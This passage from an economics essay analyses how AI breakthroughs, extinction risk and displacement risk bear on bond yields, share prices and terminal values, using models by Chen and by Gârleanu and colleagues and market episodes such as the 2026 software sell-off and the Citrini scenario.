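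None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when the forecast arrival of AI moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that most of the 13 "bad" releases were not actually bad news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. From late 2023 onwards, that probability was above 95% and could hardly rise further, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the first few releases.

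### Do people save less when they expect to die?

A common objection to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish is that hardly anyone borrows because the world may end. Doing so would also be a poor plan, since the loan must be repaid if the world survives. Someone who fears extinction may do better to prepare for the futures in which preparation helps, which usually means having savings.

However, the equation can hold without anyone borrowing if savers put aside slightly less, and there is evidence that people do this when they expect shorter lives. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them the true figure. Americans who learn early that they carry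 the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These people faced only their own deaths. Extinction should discourage saving even more, because it would also kill the children many people save for. On the other hand, doctors can estimate a patient's life expectancy more confidently than anyone can estimate AI risk. The closest historical parallel is the Cold War. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people saved less where more of them feared nuclear war. That is only a correlation, and many people would probably survive a nuclear war.

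The objection is stronger if it is about what investors believe. Halperin says in *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, that interest rates reflect roughly a wealth-weighted average of people's beliefs. The market professionals Peck interviewed said that extinction either doesn't come up or isn't what worries investors. If so, the h in bond yields is close to zero, and would be even if the true hazard were 5%.

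Investors normally correct mispricing because they can profit from it. An investor who expected others to become worried about extinction could bet against long-term bonds. If real yields rose by one point, a 30-year zero-coupon bond would lose 26% of its value. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds early enough for the winner to collect and spend the money. If extinction comes without warning, the investor who was right gains nothing, so investors have less incentive to price extinction risk correctly than to price ordinary default risk correctly.

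### What current yields rule out

In the Justified Posteriors interview, Halperin put real US yields at 1.8% for ten-year bonds and 2.6% for thirty-year bonds. The table shows how much various beliefs would change real yields from their level in a world of certain 2% growth and no catastrophes. It uses γ = 2 and assumes bond buyers share fully in the economy's growth.

| What investors expect | Ten-year yield, change in points | Thirty-year yield, change in points |
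|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years, then safety | +1.05 | +0.35 |
| 70% chance of extinction within three years, then safety | +12 | +4.0 |
| 1% yearly chance of a lasting 30% fall in consumption | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 30% growth from year ten, for certain | 0 | +37 |
| 10% chance of 30% growth from year ten | 0 | +0.35 |
| Growth of 0% or 10% a year throughout, equally likely | +1.7 | −1.7 |

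The yields Halperin quotes are incompatible with a market that is sure of explosive growth or that shares Marcus Williams's view of a 70% chance of extinction within three years. They don't rule out Hubinger's minimum of 10% within ten years. That risk would add only 0.35 points to the thirty-year yield, which would be hard to detect because long-term real yields have risen by around three points since the pandemic for reasons that probably have little to do with AI.

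A 10% chance of 30% annual growth starting in year ten also adds 0.35 points to the thirty-year yield. After 20 years of such growth, people would be so rich that the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them, so investors price the bond as if it paid only in the other 90% of cases. If investors gave explosive growth a 50% chance, the thirty-year yield would be only 2.3 points higher than usual. A low yield is therefore much better evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth than that they don't see a substantial chance of it.

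In the last row, expected growth is 5% instead of 2%, yet the thirty-year yield falls. If growth is zero, people will be far poorer than they would have been with 2% growth, and the bond will be valuable to them. Over 30 years, that possibility affects the yield more than the chance of great wealth does. With log utility, the thirty-year yield would hardly change.

Rising yields are no easier to interpret. In May 2026, yields on ordinary 30-year Treasuries reached their highest level since 2007. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes the rise partly to AI investment and partly to fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion by early June, and *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) explains how such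 borrowing adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors have to absorb. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that this raises Treasury yields most when investors see AI companies' bonds and Treasuries as close substitutes, but that AI companies' bonds have started to look riskier. Government policy also matters. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs were strongly pushing down the natural interest rate.

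Halperin would take more notice if real yields rose by another percentage point, and thinks that thirty-year real yields above 10% would mean investors expected extraordinary growth. Fear of extinction could produce the same yields, so a separate market price for growth would help tell the two apart. He regularly looks for a market for bets on GDP growth of 5% or 10%, and says there is none.

Prices in such a market would still understate the probability that investors assign to a boom, because a payment is worth less to people who are richer. Suppose growth over the next ten years will be either 2% or 10% a year, with equal probability, and a contract pays 1 in year ten if it is 10%. With γ = 2, the payment is worth about a fifth as much after a decade of 10% growth as after a decade of 2% growth. The contract would therefore cost only 17% of the price of a safe bond due on the same day.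 Interpreting that percentage as a probability would imply a one-in-six chance of a boom, even though investors believe the chance is one in two.

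## AI gains that bypass most investors

A payment during an AI boom is worth little to people the boom has made rich. But many investors may not get rich, because most of the profits could go to private companies or companies not yet founded. For those investors, a boom could be a bad time, and an asset that pays well during it would work as insurance.

### Displacement risk

In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) studied this problem for innovation in general. In their model, innovation takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while new generations collect much of the gain. Today's investors would like to buy a share of that gain in advance but can't, because the new generations aren't in the market yet. Gârleanu and colleagues call the resulting danger displacement risk.

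Kogan gives an example in *Innovation Poses Risks for Older Workers and Firms* (HuffPost). The average household consumes $100,000 a year. After ten years of successful innovation, the original households consume $120,000, while newcomers, who make up a fifth of all households, consume $200,000. Average consumption has risen by 36%, but the original households' consumption has risen by only 20%. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 0.54 times as much as before to someone whose consumption grew by 36%, and 0.69 times as much to someone whose consumption grew by 20%. An economist who used the national average would undervalue a payment due in year ten by 22% and expect an interest rate 2.5 percentage points too high.

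Growth companies, whose share prices are high relative to their assets, lose less to innovation than value companies, whose prices are low relative to their assets. Growth shares therefore keep more of their value when the gains from innovation bypass existing investors. Investors will pay more for that protection, and a higher price for the same dividends means a lower average return. This would explain why growth shares have earned less than value shares, which puzzled economists because growth shares usually look riskier.

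Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, object that the 2012 model has no inequality within a generation, where most actual inequality lies. In their own model, inventors keep part of the value of their ideas, so even shareholders in innovative companies miss some of the gain. Investors can't buy that part, because inventors can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet. Kogan and colleagues also estimated the value of new ideas from the stock market's reaction to patents. When that value rises, the market tends to return less, growth shares tend to beat value shares and inequality tends to increase. However, the model has difficulty matching the return gap between growth and value shares unless people also care how their consumption compares with other people's, so the inability to trade claims on future ideas doesn't explain the gap alone.

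Investors who own the whole stock market are exposed too. When a company joins a share index, index investors have to sell a little of their other holdings to buy it. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022, incomplete draft) reports that dividends per share of the S&P 500 have grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends, largely for this reason. If total dividends grow at 3% a year, an index investor's dividends would grow at only 1%, and the standard claim would be worth 14.3 instead of 20. In one recent case, index investors missed gains at Anthropic, which was already worth $1.5 trillion when the public could first buy its shares.

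Gârleanu and Panageas found a similar pattern among the very rich. The total wealth of billionaires quadrupled between 2003 and 2016, mostly because new families became billionaires. Those who were already billionaires in 2003 only about doubled their wealth.

### Chen's model of a breakthrough

*Hedging the Singularity* applies displacement risk to a sudden AI breakthrough, which happens with probability p each year. In Chen's main case, total consumption jumps by 50% but the typical household ends up with 25% less. Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the breakthrough and 32% of a total that is 50% larger afterward. Their dividends therefore grow to 3.2 times the earlier level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. The household can buy listed AI shares, but it can't buy founders' stakes or shares in future companies.

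With γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth m = 0.75^(−4) = 3.16 times as much to the household after a breakthrough. Let J be the factor by which a company's dividends jump, and ξ the chance that a breakthrough causes extinction. Next year's dividend, for each unit of this year's, is worth

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [1 − p + p(1 − ξ) × m × J]

today, where β = 0.96 is the weight on next year's wellbeing and g = 2% is ordinary growth. If A is the same every year, the ratio of the share price to the yearly dividend is

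A + A² + A³ + … = A / (1 − A).

Without any chance of a breakthrough, this ratio is 9.5 for all shares. With p = 1% and no extinction, A is 0.930 for non-AI companies, which gives a ratio of 13.3, and 0.987 for AI companies, which gives a ratio of about 76.

The figure of 76 is far too high. The formula assumes that AI dividends grow 3.2-fold with every breakthrough, but AI companies can't keep doubling their fraction of total dividends. Once that fraction reaches 32%, the next breakthrough raises their dividends only 2.1-fold. Chen acknowledges that the formula is an approximation and reports exact ratios in a table, where AI shares sell for 26.5 times dividends, twice the ratio for other shares.

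The exact figure can be checked by subtracting the value of the other companies from that of the whole market. The formula works for the whole market, because total dividends grow 1.5-fold in every breakthrough, and gives a ratio of 15.25. It also works for the other companies, whose dividends grow 1.2-fold every time, and gives a ratio of 13.26. If total dividends are 1, the whole market is worth 15.25 and the other companies are worth 0.85 × 13.26 = 11.27. AI shares are therefore worth the remaining 3.98, which is 26.5 times their dividends of 0.15.

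The same method shows what causes the doubling. The first and last rows of the table are Chen's, and the middle two rows change only what happens to the household.

| Household consumption after a breakthrough (p = 1%) | AI shares, price/dividend | Other shares, price/dividend | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Unchanged | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Up 50%, in line with output | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |
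| Down 25%, but a fifth of breakthroughs cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Faster dividend growth alone would make AI shares 1.2 times as expensive as other shares. The rest of the price gap is what the household pays for insurance, because AI shares return about 150% in the year of a breakthrough, when the household most needs the money. In exchange, the household accepts an expected return of 7.3% a year on AI shares, compared with 9.9% on other shares. In a year without a breakthrough, AI shares return 3.8 percentage points less than the others.

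In the last row of Chen's table, extinction risk narrows the gap between the valuations of AI shares and other shares. But the table holds p, the total annual chance of a breakthrough, at 1%, so adding extinction risk lowers the chance of a breakthrough that people survive. Most of the narrowing comes from that lower chance. If survivable breakthroughs stay at 1% a year and a 0.25% annual risk of extinction is added, AI shares still sell for 25.2 times dividends and other shares for 12.8.

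### How far to trust the model

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and most of an appendix. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest from a page and a half of instructions, while other agents ran up to 25 tests on each draft. Chen chose the best of five early drafts, let the agents revise it, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. In the preface, Chen writes that the paper's third formal result is incorrect as specified, blames the instructions, and adds that the testing agents should have caught the problem.

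The pricing results pass the check above, but other parts of the model are weak. Listed companies' dividends add up to the economy's entire consumption, which leaves nothing for private AI capital to pay out. The parameters also imply a real risk-free rate of about 10%, whereas Halperin put the ten-year real yield at 1.8%. And a higher chance of a breakthrough makes all shares more expensive, including those of companies that gain little from it. This is partly the same problem that Barro's disaster model has with power utility. If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ is 2 instead of ¼, and β changes so that shares without breakthrough risk still sell for 9.5 times dividends, AI shares sell for 19.5 times dividends and other shares for 10.8 times. AI shares are then 1.8 times as expensive, so the main result holds.

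Chen's paper compares this with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. The comparison is weak support, because faster earnings growth could have caused the same rise without any demand for insurance.

### What shares exposed to AI have earned

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that AI shares returned more on average than other shares, whereas they should return less if they are insurance. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models and handles roughly 2% of the world's AI traffic. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, money spent and active users into a single index. Each week they estimated how strongly every US share had moved with this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing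 for the overall market. They then sorted the shares by this estimate into five groups of about 680 and measured returns over the following week.

Over 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, the group most exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by 60.4 basis points (0.604%) a week. An earlier version of the study, *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu 2026), reported a gap of 64.1 basis points. The revised figure adds up to about 31 percentage points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 to 53. Chen's model implies a gap of −2.6 points between AI shares and the rest.

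The gap is still 35 to 53 basis points when the exposure estimates control for returns on technology shares, semiconductor shares or AI-themed funds. But it falls to 29.3 basis points when small companies count as much as large ones, and is then no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the usual risk factors. The gap is 10 basis points in developed markets outside the United States and too small to distinguish from zero in emerging markets. Another limitation is that OpenRouter's customers include unusually many developers and other sophisticated users.

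Borri and colleagues think the gap could be a reward for risk. Once many companies depend on a new technology, its setbacks affect the whole market, and diversification no longer protects investors from them. But the gap of 31 percentage points a year is about seven times Damodaran's estimate of the premium on US shares as a whole, and it is hard to believe that a lasting reward would be so large. Borri and colleagues also suggest investors may have kept changing their minds during those two years about which companies AI would help or harm.

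In Chen's table, if investors raised p from 0.2% to 1%, AI shares would go from 11.5 to 26.5 times dividends and other shares from 10.1 to 13.3. AI shares would gain 75% relative to the rest while investors were changing their minds, then earn less than the rest afterwards. For comparison, the gap that Borri and colleagues measured adds up to 65 points over the 108 weeks. High returns in a short sample are therefore compatible with low expected returns, just as bonds do well while interest rates are falling.

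Returns around the release of new AI models partly support this explanation. In the five trading days after a release by a leading developer, highly exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. The average gap falls to 34.3 basis points when weeks with such releases are excluded. There were 29 releases, so the gap in release weeks must have averaged at least 130 basis points. Release news therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, though investors also learn about AI from company results, customers and the press.

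The two studies may also be about different companies. Exposure to AI use is highest in retail and close to zero on average in the high-technology industry. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin has the highest exposure, and the chipmaker AMD is among the 15 with the lowest. A stock that rises in weeks when people use more AI would not necessarily gain from an AI breakthrough. This also limits the repricing explanation, which works only if investors expect the highly exposed companies to gain.

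The theory predicts lower returns only if investors lose from AI. If output rises by half, a household's consumption drops only if its share of output falls by more than a third. The growth in AI use between 2024 and 2026 was probably good for most shareholders. If so, stocks that rose with it paid off in good times, and investors should require a higher return on them, as in the third row of the table. A household can reasonably regard the same stock as risky in ordinary years and as insurance against a breakthrough. Two years without a breakthrough provide little evidence about the value of that insurance.

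Bond prices fit displacement better. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, faster displacement makes investors save more as a precaution and lowers the risk-free rate, as it does in Maresca's model of unequal wealth. Yields fell around major AI releases, though several other explanations also fit the drop.

### Wider ownership

One remedy is to let more people own shares in the AI that displaces them. In Chen's model, a household that wanted to make up a 25% fall in consumption would need AI shares whose dividends rise by as much as its consumption falls. Since dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, it would need shares that now pay 11% of its yearly consumption. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about three years' consumption. A household with large savings could afford this, but one that lives on its wages, and has the most to lose, usually couldn't.

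Opening private companies to ordinary investors would help with businesses that already exist, but no fund can buy shares in companies nobody has founded. Funds that invest in young companies also buy only some of them, and a few winners earn most of the profits. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, buyers of such funds therefore bear risk that they can't spread. New private companies have to offer higher expected returns than listed ones, even though they protect against displacement. (This can't explain the result of Borri and colleagues, because investors can easily spread their money over many listed shares.)

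A law giving the public a small stake in every new company would cover future companies and spread the risk. It would work much like a tax on the founders.

### Transfers after a breakthrough

Chen's paper also considers taxing AI owners after a breakthrough and giving the money to everyone else. At a tax rate τ, a fraction δτ of the revenue goes to waste, so higher taxes waste a larger share. If the household starts with a share α of total consumption and keeps a fraction φ of that share, its consumption after a breakthrough that raises output by a fraction η is

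(1 + η) × [φα + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα)],

measured against total consumption before the breakthrough. The paper sets α at 70% and δ at ½. In the main case (φ = η = ½), a tax of 20% is enough to bring the household back to its old consumption. In a more extreme case, output rises tenfold and the household keeps only a twentieth of its share, so its consumption halves without a transfer. A tax of less than 4% would then be enough. With a 30% tax the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before, even if 27% of the revenue went to waste.

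The paper concludes that growth can make even very wasteful transfers worthwhile. The arithmetic is right, but the model assumes that the government can find and tax AI owners, and that these owners won't move abroad, invest less or use their new wealth to block the tax. The model also has only one government, while in practice a country whose workers lose income to foreign AI companies may have few AI owners to tax.

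An expected transfer also changes share prices today. If the household believed that a tax would keep its consumption unchanged after every breakthrough, it would no longer need AI shares as insurance. Their price would fall 55%, from 26.5 to 11.8 times dividends, before any breakthrough and even if dividends were never taxed. People who had already bought the shares as insurance would bear this loss.

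Without some such protection, households might try to stop AI altogether, which is the subject of the faulty third result. In its numerical example, households can block AI permanently by giving up 1% of their consumption. A breakthrough has a 70% chance of more than doubling a household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. With γ = 10, the household prefers to block AI unless it can buy the private shares. With γ = 4, the value used for the share prices above, it would accept the gamble even without them.

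The problem with this result is how the model treats extinction. It sets consumption after extinction to zero, which gives a utility of minus infinity when γ is above 1, so people would block AI however well markets worked. The AI agents avoided this by giving extinction a utility of zero, but without the constant that Jones adds to utility, this ranks extinction above being alive. According to Chen, the result holds if extinction risk is left out. In that case, letting people share in the gains could reduce opposition to AI, though it wouldn't persuade anyone who objects because AI might kill them.

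## AI disruption and the terminal value of companies

AI can reduce the income of shareholders as well as workers. A rival with better AI may win a company's customers, or the customers may use AI to do the work themselves. These losses can take years to occur, so they mostly threaten the company's terminal value.

### How obsolescence enters a valuation

The first ten years of payments contribute 7.9 of the standard claim's value of 20. If AI makes the business obsolete at the end of year ten and the payments stop, the claim is worth only that 7.9. With a 30% chance of this outcome, its value is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 7.9 = 16.4, or 18% less than before. (Analysts treat the risk that a young company fails in much the same way, but a company that AI makes obsolete may be old and profitable.)

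An analyst can also use a price to infer how likely investors think obsolescence is. Suppose the claim falls by 30%, from 20 to 14, purely because investors fear this outcome. Certain obsolescence would reduce the claim's value by 12.1, so a fall of 6 implies that they put the chance at about one half.

Most companies decline less abruptly. Suppose half of every payment depends on a moat, an advantage that keeps rivals from copying a product and undercutting its price. If the moat lasts 20 years and the company earns only the other half afterwards, the claim is worth 16.3. If AI shortens the moat to ten years, the claim is worth 13.9, or 15% less. A company can also lose profit while keeping all its customers. If its profit margin is 20% and its costs stay the same, cutting prices by 6% reduces its profit by 30%.

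Each change in the table would, by itself, lower the standard claim from 20 to 14.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Payments may stop at the end of year ten | 49% chance |
| Payments may stop in any year | 2.1% chance a year |
| Payments are certain to stop | after 24 years |
| Payments drop once, after year ten, then grow at 3% again | by 49% |
| Payments shrink steadily after year ten | by 1.9% a year |
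| Growth is lower from today | 0.9% instead of 3% |
| Margins are lower from today | payments 30% smaller |
| Investors require a higher return | 10.1% instead of 8% |

Someone who sees only the price can't tell these apart, and the last row need not involve AI. Company accounts help distinguish some of them. Lower margins would appear in the accounts within a year or two, but a company that will become obsolete in year eleven could report excellent profits until then.

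### The software sell-off of 2026

Investors had worried about software companies for months before Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office work, in January 2026. Anthropic then released a tool for in-house lawyers, and on Tuesday 3 February Thomson Reuters fell by nearly 11% in early trading, according to The Wealth Advisor's *'Get Me Out'*. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) describes how the selling started with legal and data companies, then spread across the sector. The S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 4% that day and another 0.73% on Wednesday, its sixth straight daily loss. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) estimates the loss in market value at about $830 billion.

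Struta (2026) reported for S&P Global that by 6 February an index of North American software shares was down more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat. The S&P 500 software and services index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

For the standard claim, a 26% fall implies a 43% chance that payments stop after year ten. The implied chance is lower when more of a company's value comes from distant payments. Software shares sold for 35 times forecast earnings in 2025, according to UBS. At that price, about three-quarters of the value comes from payments after year ten, so the same fall implies a 35% chance.

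Fear of obsolescence may not explain the whole drop. BNN Bloomberg's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reported a wider move into cheaper shares and into sectors such as energy, industrials and consumer staples. Expensive shares are also sensitive to the discount rate. A half-point rise would take 15% off a share priced at 35 times earnings, compared with 9% off the standard claim. But higher rates should have hurt the rest of the market too, and the S&P 500 was flat. Some of the selling was probably panic, since The Wealth Advisor's report describes it as "get me out" trading. Fear of AI was still very likely the main cause, because prices fell within days of Anthropic's releases and companies that sell legal information fell first.

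Software shares began to recover in late June, and from July to September the index had its best quarter since 2020. By 6 October it was up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth to 20.6%, from 13.8% at the end of March. Jose also credits partnerships with AI laboratories for the recovery. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that one software fund had gained 41% since April.

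In November, chip shares fell sharply and software shares held up better. Herbert (2026), in *Software companies' shares survive the AI retreat*, a Financial Times report published in Arabic, reported that the S&P 500's software index was slightly below its level at the start of the year. If earnings forecasts in January were close to those in March, expected earnings had risen by about 6% while prices had hardly changed. For the standard claim, that would leave roughly a one-in-ten chance of obsolescence after year ten.

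The recovery is weak evidence that software companies are safe, because one good year of earnings is a poor guide to earnings more than ten years away. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat. Software companies have also sold few new shares to the public. A Barclays banker quoted in Cailian Press's Chinese report *The AI wind in US shares has changed* (2026) took this as a sign that confidence hasn't fully returned.

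Companies within the index also performed very differently. By late November the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year, as fear of AI-driven hacking raised demand for their products. Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. An investor who put equal amounts into these five shares in January would have gained at most 9%, although Herbert picked them as striking cases and other selections would have done worse.

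Certain obsolescence after year ten would reduce the value of the standard claim by 61%. Intuit's loss is close to that, so obsolescence after year ten would explain it only if investors were 96% sure of it happening. More likely, they expect Intuit's profits to suffer much sooner, or they had been paying too much for the shares.

### Palihapitiya's collapse of terminal value

In March 2026, the venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya extended the worry about software to nearly every company. His essay on X, *The Collapse Of Terminal Value* (2026), imagines AI making disruption so cheap that whoever displaces an established company soon faces a challenger with a newer model. Nobody could then forecast a company's cash flow more than about five years ahead, and investors would pay only for its current earnings. *If AI Makes Every Moat Temporary* (2026), a Forbes article, stresses that he meant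 this as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

Palihapitiya's essay starts with a company whose free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) is constant. At a required return of about 9%, such a company is worth 10 to 12 times its yearly cash flow. If AI has a 20% chance of making the company obsolete in any year, he reasons, it will last about five years, and five years of cash flow is worth 3.9 times the yearly amount.

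That shortcut slightly overstates value because it treats a 20% yearly chance of obsolescence as if every company lasted exactly five years. Some companies fail at once and others last for decades, and the late payments from the survivors are discounted more heavily than the early payments lost from the failures. The formula 1/(r − g + p), where p is the yearly chance of obsolescence, accounts for this. The essay also assumes no growth, which lowers its estimate.

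| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Palihapitiya's multiple | Formula, no growth | Formula, 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The two simplifications nearly cancel each other out, so the essay's range of 2 to 7 times free cash flow follows from its assumptions. At 5 times free cash flow, the S&P 500 would be worth $14 trillion instead of $58 trillion, a fall of about 75%.

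Palihapitiya's probability of obsolescence is the doubtful part of his argument. He thinks anything below 10% a year is hard to reconcile with what people are hearing about the pace of AI, but 10% a year would make about 63% of large companies obsolete within a decade. He infers this rate from the AI industry's expectations and gives no data on how often companies have failed. The index's price of about 21 times free cash flow also already reflects the ordinary rate at which companies decline, so an analyst should add only the extra risk from AI. If that extra risk is 1% a year, the market should fall by 17%.

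### Newspapers, oil and taxis

Investors have priced whole industries this way before. According to Palihapitiya, newspaper companies once sold for 12 to 15 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Between 2005 and 2015, as advertising moved online, that fell to 2 to 4 times. The essay cites no source for these multiples, but a simple calculation shows what they would mean. If profits are 1 in the first year and fall in equal steps to nothing in year seven, they are worth 2.8 times the first year's profit at a 9% discount rate. A price of 2 to 4 times therefore fits a business that investors expect to be gone in about seven years. (EBITDA leaves out taxes and investment, so the match is rough.)

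Tribune Company and the owner of the Philadelphia Inquirer did go bankrupt, so investors were right to worry. The essay's other examples include New York taxi licences, which fell from over $1 million to under $100,000 after Uber arrived, and oil producers. Oil producers sold for 4 to 6 times free cash flow between 2019 and 2021 because investors feared that demand would disappear before the companies could pump their reserves. The oil case counts against the argument, because major producers earned record profits in 2022 and people who had bought their shares at those prices did very well.

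### Who gets the lost profits

When newspapers lost their advertising, online companies such as Google gained much of it, and anyone who owned the whole stock market owned some of those companies. In his 75% fall, Palihapitiya counts the profits that each company loses as lost to all shareholders, but they may go to a rival, a supplier of AI, or customers who pay lower prices.

Let b be the fraction of the lost profits that today's shareholders don't recover through their other shares. The whole market is then worth 1/(r − g + pb) times its yearly payments. With the standard claim's r and g and a 10% yearly chance of obsolescence, the multiple is 6.7 if shareholders recover nothing, 10 if they recover half and 16.7 if they recover nine-tenths. The same rate of disruption therefore cuts the market's value by two-thirds in the first case and by a sixth in the last.

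The size of b depends on who benefits from AI. It is low if large listed companies take over the profits of smaller ones. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Disruption*, expects something like this, because the internet, the rise of China and the smartphone all favoured large companies. If the winners are private or don't exist yet, b is high. This is the displacement problem that investors face in Gârleanu and colleagues' model. Competition can also pass the gains to customers. Damodaran points out that a tool that lowers a company's costs may not raise its profit if its competitors can buy the same tool. In that case shareholders lose, but the public may still gain overall. Software is a mixed case, since many of its customers are listed companies that would keep part of what they saved.

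Palihapitiya also argues that a general collapse in terminal values would reverse itself. AI companies were committing $300 billion to $500 billion a year to infrastructure that is worthwhile only if it earns returns over seven to fifteen years. If investors stopped paying for profits that far ahead, this spending would dry up, AI would advance more slowly and companies' competitive advantages would look durable again. He therefore expects repeated scares and recoveries. A milder fall of 30% to 40% in terminal values would still lower the value of the standard claim by 18% to 24%.

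### The Citrini scenario

Three weeks before that essay, on 22 February, the small firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which describes disruption spreading from software to the whole economy. It is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it had helped cause that week's dip in the market.

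In the scenario, AI works extremely well. Coding tools let companies build rough copies of the software they rent, and one buyer wins a 30% discount by threatening to do this. If a software company with a 20% margin had to give every customer that discount, it would make a loss unless its costs also fell. Companies that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers lay off staff, because a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies then cut their own staff and spend the savings on more AI.

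Next, AI agents that shop around for the lowest price take profits from delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and card companies. Office workers who lose their jobs move into lower-paid work and spend less, so companies that sell to households also cut staff. Software companies are the first borrowers to default, and investors begin to doubt that well-paid professionals will repay their mortgages. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

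The trading firm Citadel Securities disagreed within days. In *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), it noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. The firm also argued that mass automation would drive up the price of computing power, and that companies would stop replacing workers once it cost more than their labor.

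Citadel's main objection is that output can't boom while total spending collapses, because in national accounting everything an economy produces is somebody's purchase. In Citrini's own example, the income workers lose moves to other people. One company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest to the company's owners or customers.

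This is a good answer to Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the accounts but never circulates. But it doesn't rule out a slump. If the workers would have spent $27 million of the lost $30 million and the new recipients spend only $15 million, sales fall by $12 million unless someone invests the difference. Output then falls too, and the accounts balance at a lower level. Citadel accepts that owners spend less of their income than workers do, and expects investment and government policy to fill the gap. Its figures on jobs and AI use describe early 2026, so they are better evidence against a crisis that year than against one in 2028.

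Software companies have so far fared better than in Citrini's scenario, where companies threatened by AI have lost 40% to 60% of their value and are slashing staff in late 2026. Intuit's shares did fall that far, but the software index recovered.

### Possible, plausible or probable

Damodaran thought neither Citrini nor most of its critics had said how likely each scenario is, which investors need to know. He calls describing one scenario in detail, or listing several, without judging their chances the weakest response to uncertainty. If the Citrini scenario is likely, an office worker with savings in shares should change both career plans and investments. If it is unlikely but would hurt that person badly, buying some protection makes sense. If it is only the worst case imaginable, he considers it almost useless except for its shock value.

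A possible 38% fall in the market lowers its expected value by 0.4% if the probability of the fall is 1%, by 3.8% if it is 10%, and by 19% if it is 50%. Investors could reasonably ignore an expected loss of 0.4%, but they would have to act on one of 19%.

Damodaran thinks a full analysis, which would assign a probability to every outcome, is almost impossible so early in AI's development. He instead suggests a rougher test that he uses for the stories behind company valuations. A scenario is possible if it can happen, plausible if some evidence supports it, and probable if an analyst can estimate how likely it is.

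By this test, he rates the Citrini scenario as possible but not plausible, because it requires AI to replace workers quickly in most industries. He gives the same rating to the opposite scenario, in which AI tools are little more than distractions. He considers it plausible that AI will displace workers in some industries, such as software and parts of finance, and help workers elsewhere. The outcome he considers probable is similar, with a few tools changing whole businesses, but profits arriving later than AI's advocates expect. He bases this on AI's errors, the delays in every earlier disruption, and people's attachment to familiar products, such as the typewriters that survived for years after the personal computer arrived.

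The test makes people say how seriously they take their own scenarios, and that alone would have improved the argument over Citrini. But Damodaran gives no probability for "possible, not plausible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in twenty. That difference matters for a loss this large, and without a number readers can't calculate an expected loss. His reasons about habits and institutions, which change slowly, should also hold for longer than his judgement about AI's errors in early 2026, which can go out of date within months.

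### Cash flows or discount rate

Investors can diversify away the risk that AI disrupts a single company, so that risk belongs in the company's expected cash flows. In the Citrini scenario, companies lose their profits at the same time as many households lose their incomes, so part of the risk belongs in the discount rate r.

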